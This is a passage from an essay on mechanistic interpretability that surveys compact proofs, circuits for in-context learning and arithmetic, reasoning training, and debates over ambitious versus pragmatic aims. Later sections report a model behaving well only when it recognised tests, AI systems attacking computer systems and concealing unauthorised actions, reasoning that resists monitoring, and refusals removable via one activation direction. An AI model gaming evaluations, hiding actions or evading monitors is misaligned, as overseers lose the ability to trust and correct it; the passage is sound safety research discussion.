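| The network's separate pathways and its indifference to order | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also the way attention grows with the size of a number | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, but without using the fact that some quantities hardly vary | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The last two rows show that understanding one more fact about the network can double the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

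It is hard for a wrong explanation to score well on this measure, because a proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. If someone claimed that the network copies the last number it reads, a proof based on that claim could guarantee very little. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose attention fitted the description more closely. The measure therefore reflects how faithful an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which judges explanations by a range of virtues, treats proof length as a measure of simplicity and the tightness of the guarantee as a measure of accuracy.

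However, a weak guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is wrong. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the errors were small, but the proof had to cover the worst case, in which they all added up. That made the guarantee worthless. In a network with many layers, the same thing could happen to a good explanation. The guarantee also concerns only accuracy, so two different accounts of the same network might both support good proofs.

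*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) recounts how researchers have since applied the method to modular addition and related operations, where more detailed explanations again gave better guarantees. But people have had to write these proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to using them on larger models.

### From readable information to a mechanism

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out the steps researchers need to take between finding something inside a network and claiming to know a mechanism. They draw on the history of neuroscience, where people have confused the same steps. They warn that the result at every step depends partly on how researchers measure it. Activation patching, for instance, can give different results depending on how the researcher corrupts the input.

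Researchers first have to choose what to study, such as single neurons, features, circuits or the activity of a whole population. Hu and colleagues think this choice should itself be a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read information about a task from the population's activity when they excluded the neurons that individually responded to it, so someone who looked only at single neurons would have missed that information.

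Once researchers can read information from a system, they still need to find out whether the system uses it. They can read an object's category from activity in many parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. The chip's transistors that appeared to respond to brightness are an extreme case, since their activity had no direct connection with brightness.

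An intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does. Temporarily silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing at once, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the singing recovers. The silencing evidently disturbs other regions that the song depends on, so its immediate effect is a poor guide to what the silenced region does. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a part supposedly performs, then predicting which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave alone. The swap from DDEF is a prediction of this kind.

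Even a correct list of roles doesn't show how the parts work together. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, the activity of neurons on both sides of its brain predicts that movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not recover in time for the movement. Each side can apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which researchers could not have learned by silencing only one side.

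Finally, researchers should find out which parts of a mechanism stay the same in other conditions and other networks. In differently trained language models, different attention heads have sometimes carried out much the same algorithm. Independently trained sparse autoencoders may likewise learn different individual features that occupy the same wider space. In such cases, the explanation should describe what is stable and treat the particular heads or features as details of one network.

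These steps would have prevented most of the mistaken conclusions someone might draw from the chip, but they don't guarantee a unique explanation. Hu and colleagues give no threshold for how much evidence each step needs, and they expect researchers to repeat the steps, because a result at the end may show that the first choice was wrong. For example, a researcher who described modular addition only in terms of angles would find that her account failed for pizza networks. She would then have to decide whether to explain one kind of network in detail or look for the more abstract algorithm that both kinds share.

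## Do explanations of single behaviours add up to an explanation of general ability?

Researchers could have a correct, well-tested explanation of how a language model does each of a thousand tasks and still not know why it can learn another. Suppose a tourist has memorised a thousand Finnish sentences, all of which a fluent speaker can also say. Someone could correctly explain how each of them says each sentence. Those explanations would fully account for the tourist's ability, but they would leave out what lets the fluent speaker say a sentence she has never heard.

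A language model might handle every task in its own way, or it might use a small number of shared parts across tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes the first possibility as the worst case. A circuit for each task would then leave us no better off than having the full model. If tasks share parts, an account of those parts and how they combine could cover tasks that nobody has studied.

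### Can general thought be divided into parts?

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the mind has modules for jobs like seeing, but that the systems we think with are not modular. A module uses only a limited range of information. For example, in a well-known illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after you measure them, because your visual system can't use what you have just learned.

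When someone is deciding what to believe, by contrast, anything they know could be relevant. Fodor called this kind of thinking isotropic. Someone who finds a wet kitchen floor might think of the old dishwasher, last night's storm, the dog, or something a neighbour said about the pipes. Fodor also called such thinking Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, because how strongly the person should believe that a pipe has burst depends on how well this fits with everything else they believe. He concluded that the central systems that do this thinking have few internal boundaries for scientists to find, and he doubted that anyone would explain them soon.

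Herbert Simon gave a reason for optimism in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, which means that interactions within each part are much stronger than interactions between parts. One of his examples was heat in a building. Suppose there are two rooms, each with two cubicles. Heat passes between the cubicles of a room at a rate k, and between each cubicle and its neighbour in the other room at a much lower rate ε. Temperature differences within a room then fade at a rate of about 2k, and differences between the rooms at a rate of 2ε. If k is 5 per hour and ε is 0.05, a difference within a room shrinks by 63% in about 6 minutes, while a difference between the rooms takes 10 hours to shrink as much. Someone studying one room over a few minutes can therefore ignore the other, and predicting what happens overnight requires only each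 room's average temperature.

Simon also argued that evolution favours systems built from stable parts. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 pieces and whose unfinished work falls apart whenever the phone rings. If there is a 1% chance of a call each time a piece is added, a watchmaker who builds the whole watch in one go finishes about one attempt in 23,000. A watchmaker who first builds stable assemblies of ten pieces finishes about nine in ten attempts at an assembly.

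Training a neural network is not much like this. Each step adjusts all the weights together and an interruption loses nothing, so Simon's watchmaker argument gives us little reason to expect a trained network to be nearly decomposable. Fodor's argument isn't decisive either, because a system with access to everything can still have separate parts. A search engine can return any page it has collected, yet engineers can explain it by the parts that collect, index and rank pages. The ranking part would be the hard one to explain, because it has to pick out what is relevant, which is the problem that worried Fodor.

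### Learning from examples in the prompt

The best candidate for a general mechanism in language models is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt. Given "hot → cold, tall → short, wet →", a model usually continues with "dry", even though its weights don't change and the prompt contains no instruction to give opposites.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a simple circuit of two attention heads might be responsible for most in-context learning. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A head in an early layer has added information about the preceding token to each token's vector, so the vector for "sat" records that it follows "cat". At the second "cat", a head in a later layer has a query that matches tokens recorded as following "cat", so it attends to "sat" and raises the probability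 of "sat" as the next token. Once the model has written "sat", the same two steps lead to "on". Olsson and colleagues call the later head an induction head. It also works on repeated sequences of random tokens, so it isn't just storing common phrases.

Knowing the circuit also lets us predict some errors. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model with induction heads is better at predicting the end of "Dursleys" when the name comes up again. But it is worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

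Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this advantage, measured in loss, rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. One-layer models showed no such rise and formed no induction heads, because an induction head needs the output of an earlier layer. When the researchers changed the design so that a single layer could use information about the preceding token, in-context learning improved in one-layer models too. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues said that their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

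Later experiments on larger models gave more support to explanations based on attention heads other than induction heads. A function vector is a direction in a model's activations that represents a task, such as giving opposites. Researchers can get one by averaging the output of certain attention heads over many prompts for the task. Adding it to the activations for a prompt with no useful examples often makes the model do the task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that only some of these heads are induction heads.

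Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion weights. They gave each model ten examples of a task and a new case. Removing the function vector heads lowered accuracy much more than removing the induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads lowered accuracy no more than removing random heads, provided the researchers left the main function vector heads in place.

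The conflict with Olsson and colleagues arises partly because the two papers are about different abilities. Predicting the 500th token better than the 50th is different from learning a task from ten examples, and induction heads mattered more for the first ability in most of the models that Yin and Steinhardt tested. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads began as induction heads and changed later in training, so the simpler mechanism may be a step towards the more general one.

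A function vector shows where a model represents the task, but not how the model works out the task or performs it. Some of the missing steps are now known. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) finds that the heads attend more to examples that make the task clear. For example, 2 → 4 could be doubling, squaring or adding 2, but 3 → 6 rules out the last two. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) finds that some heads that respond to the task make the correct answer less likely.

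Gao and Gao (2026) provide the fullest account so far in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They gave three models, each with three to four billion weights, a list of sentences with made-up labels. Sentences about pleasant events might have the label "foo" and sentences about bad ones "bar". The models could not have memorised these pairings, because the labels mean nothing outside the prompt.

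In Qwen3-4B, one of the models, about twenty heads in the middle layers record at each label the class of the sentence before it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety later heads attend to the labels whose recorded class matches the new sentence's, and copy those labels. This is like an induction head that matches by meaning instead of by exact token. A test of literal copying could easily miss such heads, which may be another reason for the disagreement about induction heads.

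Gao and Gao tested each step with interventions. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt reversed the answer, and this effect passed through the information the later heads copy. Replacing a pleasant sentence with an unpleasant one also shifted the answer, but that effect passed through the information the heads match. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class had little effect.

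They also found parts that control the lookup. One signal depends on whether any label has appeared twice. Without this signal, the later heads attend mainly to the start of the prompt and favour neither label. About two dozen other heads make the model less likely to choose the most recent label, which it would otherwise choose too often. The overall procedure is the same in all three models, but different heads carry it out.

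This is a good explanation of how a model learns a new labelling, although it covers only two classes, short sentences and up to twelve examples. A formula for how the later heads divide their attention failed on longer prompts. More importantly, the circuit doesn't explain how the model knows that a meal with cold soup and a rude waiter is unpleasant, only how the lookup applies that knowledge to a new purpose. If other in-context learning works like this, the lookup explains how a model can apply its abilities to a new task, but not how it got so many abilities.

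### Arithmetic by many small rules

Those other abilities may have little in common. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models answer short problems such as 226 − 68. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers to the end of the prompt, and the feed-forward stages in the second half of the network then produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer account for most of this computation. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules, such as "active when the answer is between 150 and 180".

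Several rules together can give an answer that no single rule gives. Suppose the correct answer is 158. One rule covers answers from 150 to 180 and another covers answers ending in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178. A third rule covers numbers with a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and only 158 fits all three. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and the model gives the answer with the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics.

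Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on others. The account also helps explain the model's mistakes. On problems it got wrong, the rules together pushed slightly less strongly than usual towards the correct answer, though there was no shortage of rules for those problems.

Other researchers have described language models as adding in a way closer to the circular method that Nanda and colleagues found in their small network. In 2024 Tianyi Zhou and colleagues found features that repeat at regular intervals as a number increases. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argued that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add them by combining angles. Nikankin and colleagues think the repeating features are only part of the mechanism.

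The angle-adding and separate-rules accounts may be partly compatible, because a neuron that is active for every answer ending in 8 has a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. But if a model adds angles, rotating its representation of one number by a fixed amount should change the answer by the same amount whatever the second number is. If it uses a collection of separate rules, the change could vary with the second number.

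If Nikankin and colleagues are right, an explanation of subtraction is of limited help in explaining multiplication, since about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were not important for the others. The explanation also gives us no reason to expect correct answers far outside the range the rules cover. The results apply to answers given without written working and to numbers up to about 1,000, which these models mostly process as single tokens. A model that writes out the school method column by column can go well beyond that range by applying its small rules repeatedly.

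### Do different tasks share parts?

Merullo and colleagues looked for parts of a model that are used for two tasks that seem to have little in common. In one, the model chooses between two names, a task for which Wang, Variengien and colleagues had found a circuit in GPT-2 small. In the other, the model is given a description of objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to name the colour of one of them. In GPT-2 Medium, 25 of the 32 most important heads were the same for both tasks. In each task, early heads detect a repeated word, which helps later heads choose what to copy.

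GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. In the name task, some heads stop later heads from attending to the wrong name. In the colour task, these heads were active but acted on all the colours alike. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave more as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This is better evidence of reuse than the overlap, because the researchers used an explanation of one task to correctly predict how to improve performance on another.

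Two tasks can depend on the same parts of a model without working in the same way, so overlap between their circuits is, alone, weak evidence of a shared mechanism. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched for circuits for six tasks in five models. When they treated each attention head and each feed-forward stage as one part, even circuits for unrelated tasks such as addition and school science questions shared most of their parts. With one of their two search methods, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did.

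At the level of single neurons, the results were nearly the opposite. Removing a task's own circuit damaged performance on that task by 29.4 points more than removing another task's circuit, but different examples of the same task used mostly different neurons. The circuits also depended on the method used to find them. Those that the two methods found for the same task had less in common than those that one of the methods found for two different tasks.

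So how much tasks appear to share a mechanism depends on what researchers count as a part and how they search for it. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) finds that, in one setting, an average of 73% of the heads it associates with a task were the same for two ways of asking for that task, while unrelated tasks often used different heads. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) sensibly warns against assuming that mechanisms are, or are not, reused in a new setting.

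### What does reasoning training change?

Reinforcement learning has made language models much better at mathematics and programming. It might do this by creating new mechanisms or by making better use of those already in the base model, which is the model before this training.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that reinforcement learning helps a model make better use of abilities it already has. The researchers made the base model Olmo-3-7B begin every answer with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay". Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%, while a version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. The trained version was more likely to begin this way without being made to. After the first couple of tokens, the two versions made similar predictions when given the same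 text.

In one stage of Olmo's training data, 83% of the artificial examples of reasoning began with "Okay". To test whether this explained the word's effect on the model's answers, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller set of data and trained the model again. Starting an answer with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% without the replacement. When they also changed the data so that "Okay" introduced questions, starting with "Okay" made the model write a question instead of solving the problem. The opening word evidently selects a way of continuing that the model has already learned, but these experiments don't show how the model carries out the reasoning that follows.

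In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild trained models out of base models. They sorted the sentences in each trained model's reasoning into a small number of types, such as checking a result or going back to an earlier step. For each type, they found a direction that they could add to the base model's activations to make it produce sentences of that type. They used the trained model to determine which direction to add and when.

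These hybrids recovered about 76% of the improvement from reinforcement learning, but only 11% of the improvement when the trained model had learned by imitating another model's reasoning. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has. But knowing when to use them may be a large part of the ability. Someone who knows every chess tactic but not when to use each one is a poor player. The hybrids still depended on a trained model for the timing.

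In a more controlled experiment, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught small models to solve arithmetic puzzles written in made-up symbols. Some puzzles gave a starting number and a list of operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. One group of models learned to work forwards, another to work backwards from the result, and a third learned both methods but chose between them at random. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the third group got at least 95% right, because the models had learned which method suited which puzzle. The groups with one method levelled off at about 60% and 50%, and no group developed a new method.

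Several other results support this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model got right only after training, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. Longer training also produced a modest but real gain in reasoning. According to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), later training improves reasoning only when the model has learned the basic steps in pretraining. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), small models improved at tic-tac-toe by using information in the prompt better, not by developing strategic reasoning.

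But *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, also cites evidence that trained models can find solutions that their base models never produce. These experiments used small or mid-sized models and much less training than the leading companies use. A model that proves a new theorem has certainly found a solution that wasn't in its training data, though it may have built the proof from familiar steps. If so, much of what we need to explain is how it combines them.

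### Does "emergence" explain anything?

Yudkowsky argued in a 2007 essay, *The Futility of Emergence*, that calling something emergent doesn't explain it. The objection applies to abilities like these, which people often say emerge from training or scale. He suggested deleting the word to see what changes. "Intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" predicts nothing more than "intelligence is a product of neurons firing" does. People may stop looking for the mechanism because the word makes them feel they have an answer.

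The philosopher William Wimsatt gave the word "emergent" a more definite meaning. He used it for properties of a whole that depend on how its parts are organised, such as a clock's ability to keep time. Properties that are just sums over the parts, such as the clock's weight, are not emergent. On this definition, a property can be emergent and still have a complete mechanistic explanation.

Wimsatt's definition makes "emergent" a claim that could be false. The bag of heuristics is close to a sum, because each neuron adds its own contribution to the scores. An induction head, by contrast, is useful only if an earlier head has recorded which token came before. Yudkowsky's objection still applies to anyone who calls an ability emergent and stops there, because the definition implies that organisation matters but doesn't specify what that organisation is.

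In AI, "emergent" usually has another meaning. Jason Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability in 2022 as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack. This definition describes how scores change with model size, and Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a graph of those scores can mislead. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises steadily from 0.7 to 0.9 and then to 0.98, the score goes from 3% to 35% to 82%, which looks like a sudden new ability.

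The jump in in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues found is harder to dismiss as an effect of scoring, since it also appears as a bump in the loss during training. In that case, "emergence" was a label for something unexplained, and induction heads explain part of it. Calling an ability emergent can also rest on a wrong assumption. Researchers had described reflection and checking as emerging during reinforcement learning, but Venhoff and colleagues' results suggest that base models can already do both.

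### From known parts to an unfamiliar task

To explain general ability, researchers would also have to explain what a model does with its parts when it is given a task nobody prepared it for. They know something about how models select parts. An opening word can start a chain of reasoning, a function vector can set the task, and reinforcement learning can match a method to a type of puzzle. In each case, though, the researchers already knew the options. Explaining how a model finds the relevant ability among everything it has learned is much harder. Attention can find what is relevant in the prompt, but it doesn't search the knowledge in the weights the same way.

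Researchers know less about how models combine parts than about the parts themselves. The attribution graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas" shows one combination, in which the output of one step becomes the input of the next. A general account would specify which steps can feed into which others, so that someone who knew a model could do two things separately could work out whether it could do one after the other. A list of parts isn't enough for this, because what a part does can depend on what the other parts are doing, as it does for the backup heads in GPT-2 and the heads that work against recent labels.

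An unfamiliar task may also need a part that the model doesn't have yet. Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch to study how such a part forms. The networks didn't develop the signal that controls the lookup when labels that appeared only once were reliable. When the researchers made those labels unpredictable, four of five networks learned the task, and all four developed the signal. The experiment explains the part by showing what it is for and when it forms.

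While answering a prompt, a model has to hold anything new in its activations or write it down. The link between "bar" and bad meals is a small example. A long written chain of reasoning could contain much more, including a method that the model works out and then follows. Nobody has explained in similar detail how a model does that.

An explanation of general ability should let us predict which new tasks a model will learn. If Gao and Gao's circuit is how a model learns new labels, the model should fail when the labels depend on something it doesn't represent by the middle layers, such as whether a sentence has an even number of letters. Extra examples shouldn't help much unless the model can write out its count of the letters before answering.

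## Must an explanation give full understanding, or are prediction and control enough?

Researchers can often predict or change what a language model does without knowing how the model does it, much as sailors could predict the tides from tables long before anyone could explain the tides. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether prediction and control are enough.

### The ambitious aim

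Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse networks, wants to understand neural networks fully. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he argues that some hypotheses about a model are very hard to tell apart from its behavior alone. An honest model and one that only pretends to be honest might give the same answers in every test. He compares such testing to debugging a program by printing a few values as it runs. Each value gives a little information, but together they can mislead. A debugger shows the program's state at every step, and programmers who switch to one often discover that several of their assumptions were wrong.

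Gao also argues that understanding will help with future models, which will probably differ a lot from today's. Someone who fixes a software fault by changing settings until the program works can't say when the fix will fail. Knowing why the fix works would give them a better idea of which changes would break it.

Gao also thinks the field has made good progress. The GPT-2 circuit for choosing between two names uses 1,664 channels, 64 in each of its attention heads. Circuits in sparse networks account for behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He admits the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new networks to be easy to explain.

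Nobody has a precise definition of full understanding, but researchers can measure progress towards it. For example, they can replace a network's activations with the values an explanation implies and check whether the network performs as well as before. According to Gao, every current method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have thought of. He sees this as room for improvement, though a sceptic could take it as a sign that full understanding is out of reach.

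One reader who replied to Gao asked what full understanding could mean. If it means that one person can answer any question about a model from memory, nobody could hold that much detail. If she may look up details, she still has to show that nothing elsewhere in the network would change her answer, so she needs the whole network again. If she only has to give well-supported answers that might be wrong, the reader saw little difference from the less ambitious work that Gao was arguing against. When researchers removed some of GPT-2's attention heads, backup heads took over, which shows that parts elsewhere in a network can change the answer.

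This seems right about full understanding of a large model, but Gao's two arguments don't depend on understanding being complete. His team understood one tiny behaviour of a sparse network in detail, which let them predict that the network would close long nested lists wrongly.

### The pragmatic aim

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend that researchers start with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then choose a proxy task and try the simplest methods first. A proxy task is a test on today's models that gives objective feedback about progress on the problem.

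Their main example comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to get a steering vector, a direction they could add to or subtract from the activations. When they subtracted the direction associated with being tested, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

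The researchers repaired an important safety evaluation while knowing very little about how Sonnet recognised tests. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on, did no better than the steering vector. Nanda, Engels and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify whether such a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness of the test or from a side effect. Subtracting any large vector might make a model behave worse, so researchers also need to try unrelated vectors of the same length.

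The DeepMind team's experience with sparse autoencoders supports the same conclusion. They spent much of 2024 improving the autoencoders, and measured success by how accurately one reconstructed activations with only a few active features. They later realised they didn't know what a smaller error implied about understanding. They learned more from testing specific predictions. For instance, they expected classifiers built on these features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders also helped people discover things they hadn't thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a particular person or thing.

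Nanda, Engels and colleagues think that ambitious work is one bet among several, and that researchers should judge it by what it lets them do.

### Can a useful tool explain nothing?

If researchers judge tools only by their usefulness, they will favour some that explain nothing. The steering vector beat more elaborate methods, but it doesn't show how Sonnet recognised a test or why that changed its behaviour. Centaur also predicts people's choices without showing how people make them. If researchers rewarded only such successes, they might end up with many ways to control models but little idea of when those methods will stop working.

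Nanda, Engels and colleagues answer that a proxy task can require understanding. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. A researcher who thinks she knows why a model deceives people can also predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the deception. If a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations, removing that direction should make it comply with harmful requests.

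These last two tests are close to Woodward's, because they concern what would happen under an intervention. They answer much of the objection, although a tool can still succeed without revealing a mechanism. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents did better on a test that involved investigating a deliberately misaligned model when they had the researchers' non-mechanistic descriptions of the model's activations.

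A method can also do well on a proxy task without solving the problem behind it. Nanda, Engels and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such models but miss a model that lied more carefully. Another reader of Gao's post worried that developers who use a signal from inside a model to improve it may teach it to hide whatever the signal detects. That reader hoped a deeper understanding would let developers correct the cause instead, but nobody has yet shown this in a large model.

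### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026 Anthropic announced a similar change. Jack Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This proved difficult, and the team now prioritizes research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

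The Anthropic team wants to detect misaligned reasoning directly from activations, partly because people can now learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The other reason is that there are now more incidents to investigate. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation led it to do so.

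The team still does some basic science, including research on how models think and how training generalises to new situations. It now also describes a model's thinking at several levels of abstraction, instead of relying mainly on breaking networks into parts. Methods that translate activations into text have proved more tractable than complete explanations, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on them. But Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence against misaligned behaviour.

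The change is understandable, given how much the company's attribution graphs had left unexplained. It still leaves room for explanation, because an investigator who asks why Claude attacked a particular system can find the causes of that event without a theory of everything Claude does.

### Are large networks too complex to grasp?

Some critics think that mechanistic interpretability was aiming at something impossible. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that nobody is likely to reduce a terabyte-sized model to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Scientists who study other complex systems, such as the weather, rarely start from the smallest parts and instead look for higher-level patterns. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended doing the same with AI, for example by studying how a whole network represents a concept such as honesty.

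Nick Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is much more hopeful. He is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, and he helped find some of the early evidence for superposition but has come to think that he misread it. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network. When he trained a version of the same size on the same data, with ordinary improvements to the design, he could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer.

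Cammarata thinks many neurons that seem to do unrelated things started with one job and expanded into related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90% of these sides had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs. He warns that these percentages depend on what counts as one job, and calls his view a working hypothesis.

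A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), concludes that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) reports in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in certain models raised their loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that an explanation could ignore most neuron activity at any moment. But a model could lose a rare ability even if its average loss rose only slightly.

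Even if Cammarata is right, a readable network can be too large to understand. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons in its feed-forward layers. Someone who spent one minute reading about each would need more than 13 years of full-time work, and would learn what the neurons respond to but not how they work together. Cammarata's evidence counts against the idea that networks are hopelessly tangled, but it doesn't show that a whole network can be explained briefly.

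### Understanding as compression

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the opposite of Hendrycks and Hiscott's view, is the conjecture that people can understand the important explanations of what a network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this is true, but they don't claim to have proved it.

There is reason to expect at least some explanations to be short. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* connects understanding with compression, following a 2019 paper by the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld. A good explanation uses a regularity in many observations to replace them with something shorter. For example, writing out all 12,769 answers for addition modulo 113 takes about 87,000 bits, while stating the rule takes one sentence.

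Most lists of that length have no such rule, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long lists. No method could shorten more than about one in 500 of all possible lists by 10 bits or more. But training doesn't pick a network's behaviour at random. A network that correctly adds pairs it never saw in training must have picked up a regularity, so an explanation can compress its behaviour.

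This argument supports optimism about a model's methods more than about the facts it has learned. A language model has learned the capitals of countries, the plots of novels and the birthdays of actors, and no rule will generate all of these. We can still explain how it retrieves them, just as we can understand how a library's catalogue works without reading the books. Abilities made of many separate rules, as arithmetic seems to be in some language models, are harder to explain, because the whole account is long even though each rule is simple. Optimism may therefore be justified for some of a model's abilities and not for others.

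### The explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also propose standards for choosing between explanations. To count as mechanistic, an explanation must be about the network itself, refer to real things inside it, give a causal chain and make falsifiable predictions. The other standards, which they call explanatory virtues, come from four traditions.

| Tradition | What makes an explanation better |
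|---|---|
| Bayesian | It makes the observed data probable, makes definite predictions, was plausible beforehand and connects separate observations |
| Kuhnian, after the historian of science Thomas Kuhn | It is accurate, consistent, simple and broad, and it succeeds on data that nobody had when they proposed it (fruitfulness) |
| Deutschian, after the physicist David Deutsch | It could turn out to be false, and nobody could easily adjust it to fit different results |
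| Nomological, after Hempel | It appeals to general laws |

They give most of these virtues a formula. For example, this measures how well an explanation E connects two observations:

log₂ [P(x₁ and x₂ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E))]

Suppose an explanation gives each of two odd mistakes a probability of 0.1. If it treats them as unrelated, it gives the pair a probability of 0.01 and scores 0. If it traces them to a shared cause and gives the pair a probability of 0.08, it scores 3.

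Simplicity is harder to define, because different measures can rank the same explanations differently. Suppose one sparse autoencoder describes an activation with three features from a list of 1,000, and another uses two features from a list of a million. The second uses fewer features, but its description is longer in bits. Specifying a feature takes about 10 bits with the shorter list and 20 with the longer one, so the first description takes about 30 bits and the second about 40, ignoring how active the features are. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer to count bits in this case, partly because doing so discourages researchers from splitting features into smaller and smaller ones.

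They rate four current approaches. Clustering, the simplest, groups inputs or activations in ways that can be checked but don't reveal causes. Sparse autoencoders do well on accuracy and reuse the same features for many inputs, but researchers can often improve the fit by adding features without a good reason. Circuits explain causes better but connect different behaviours less well, since researchers usually study one task at a time. Compact proofs do best overall because they reward both accuracy and simplicity.

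These ratings are the two philosophers' own judgements of how much each approach values each virtue. They don't measure how good the resulting explanations are.

### When the criteria disagree

The network that closes Python lists is simple enough to show how these standards can conflict. Here are three possible accounts of it, with invented figures for how often each correctly predicts the network's output and how long each account is in bits.

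| Account | Correct predictions | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One part detects that a list is inside another, and makes the network write two brackets | 96% | 100 |
| The network averages an "open bracket" signal over the tokens so far, and writes two brackets if the average is high enough | 99% | 150 |
| The complete list of weights | 100% | 1,000,000 |

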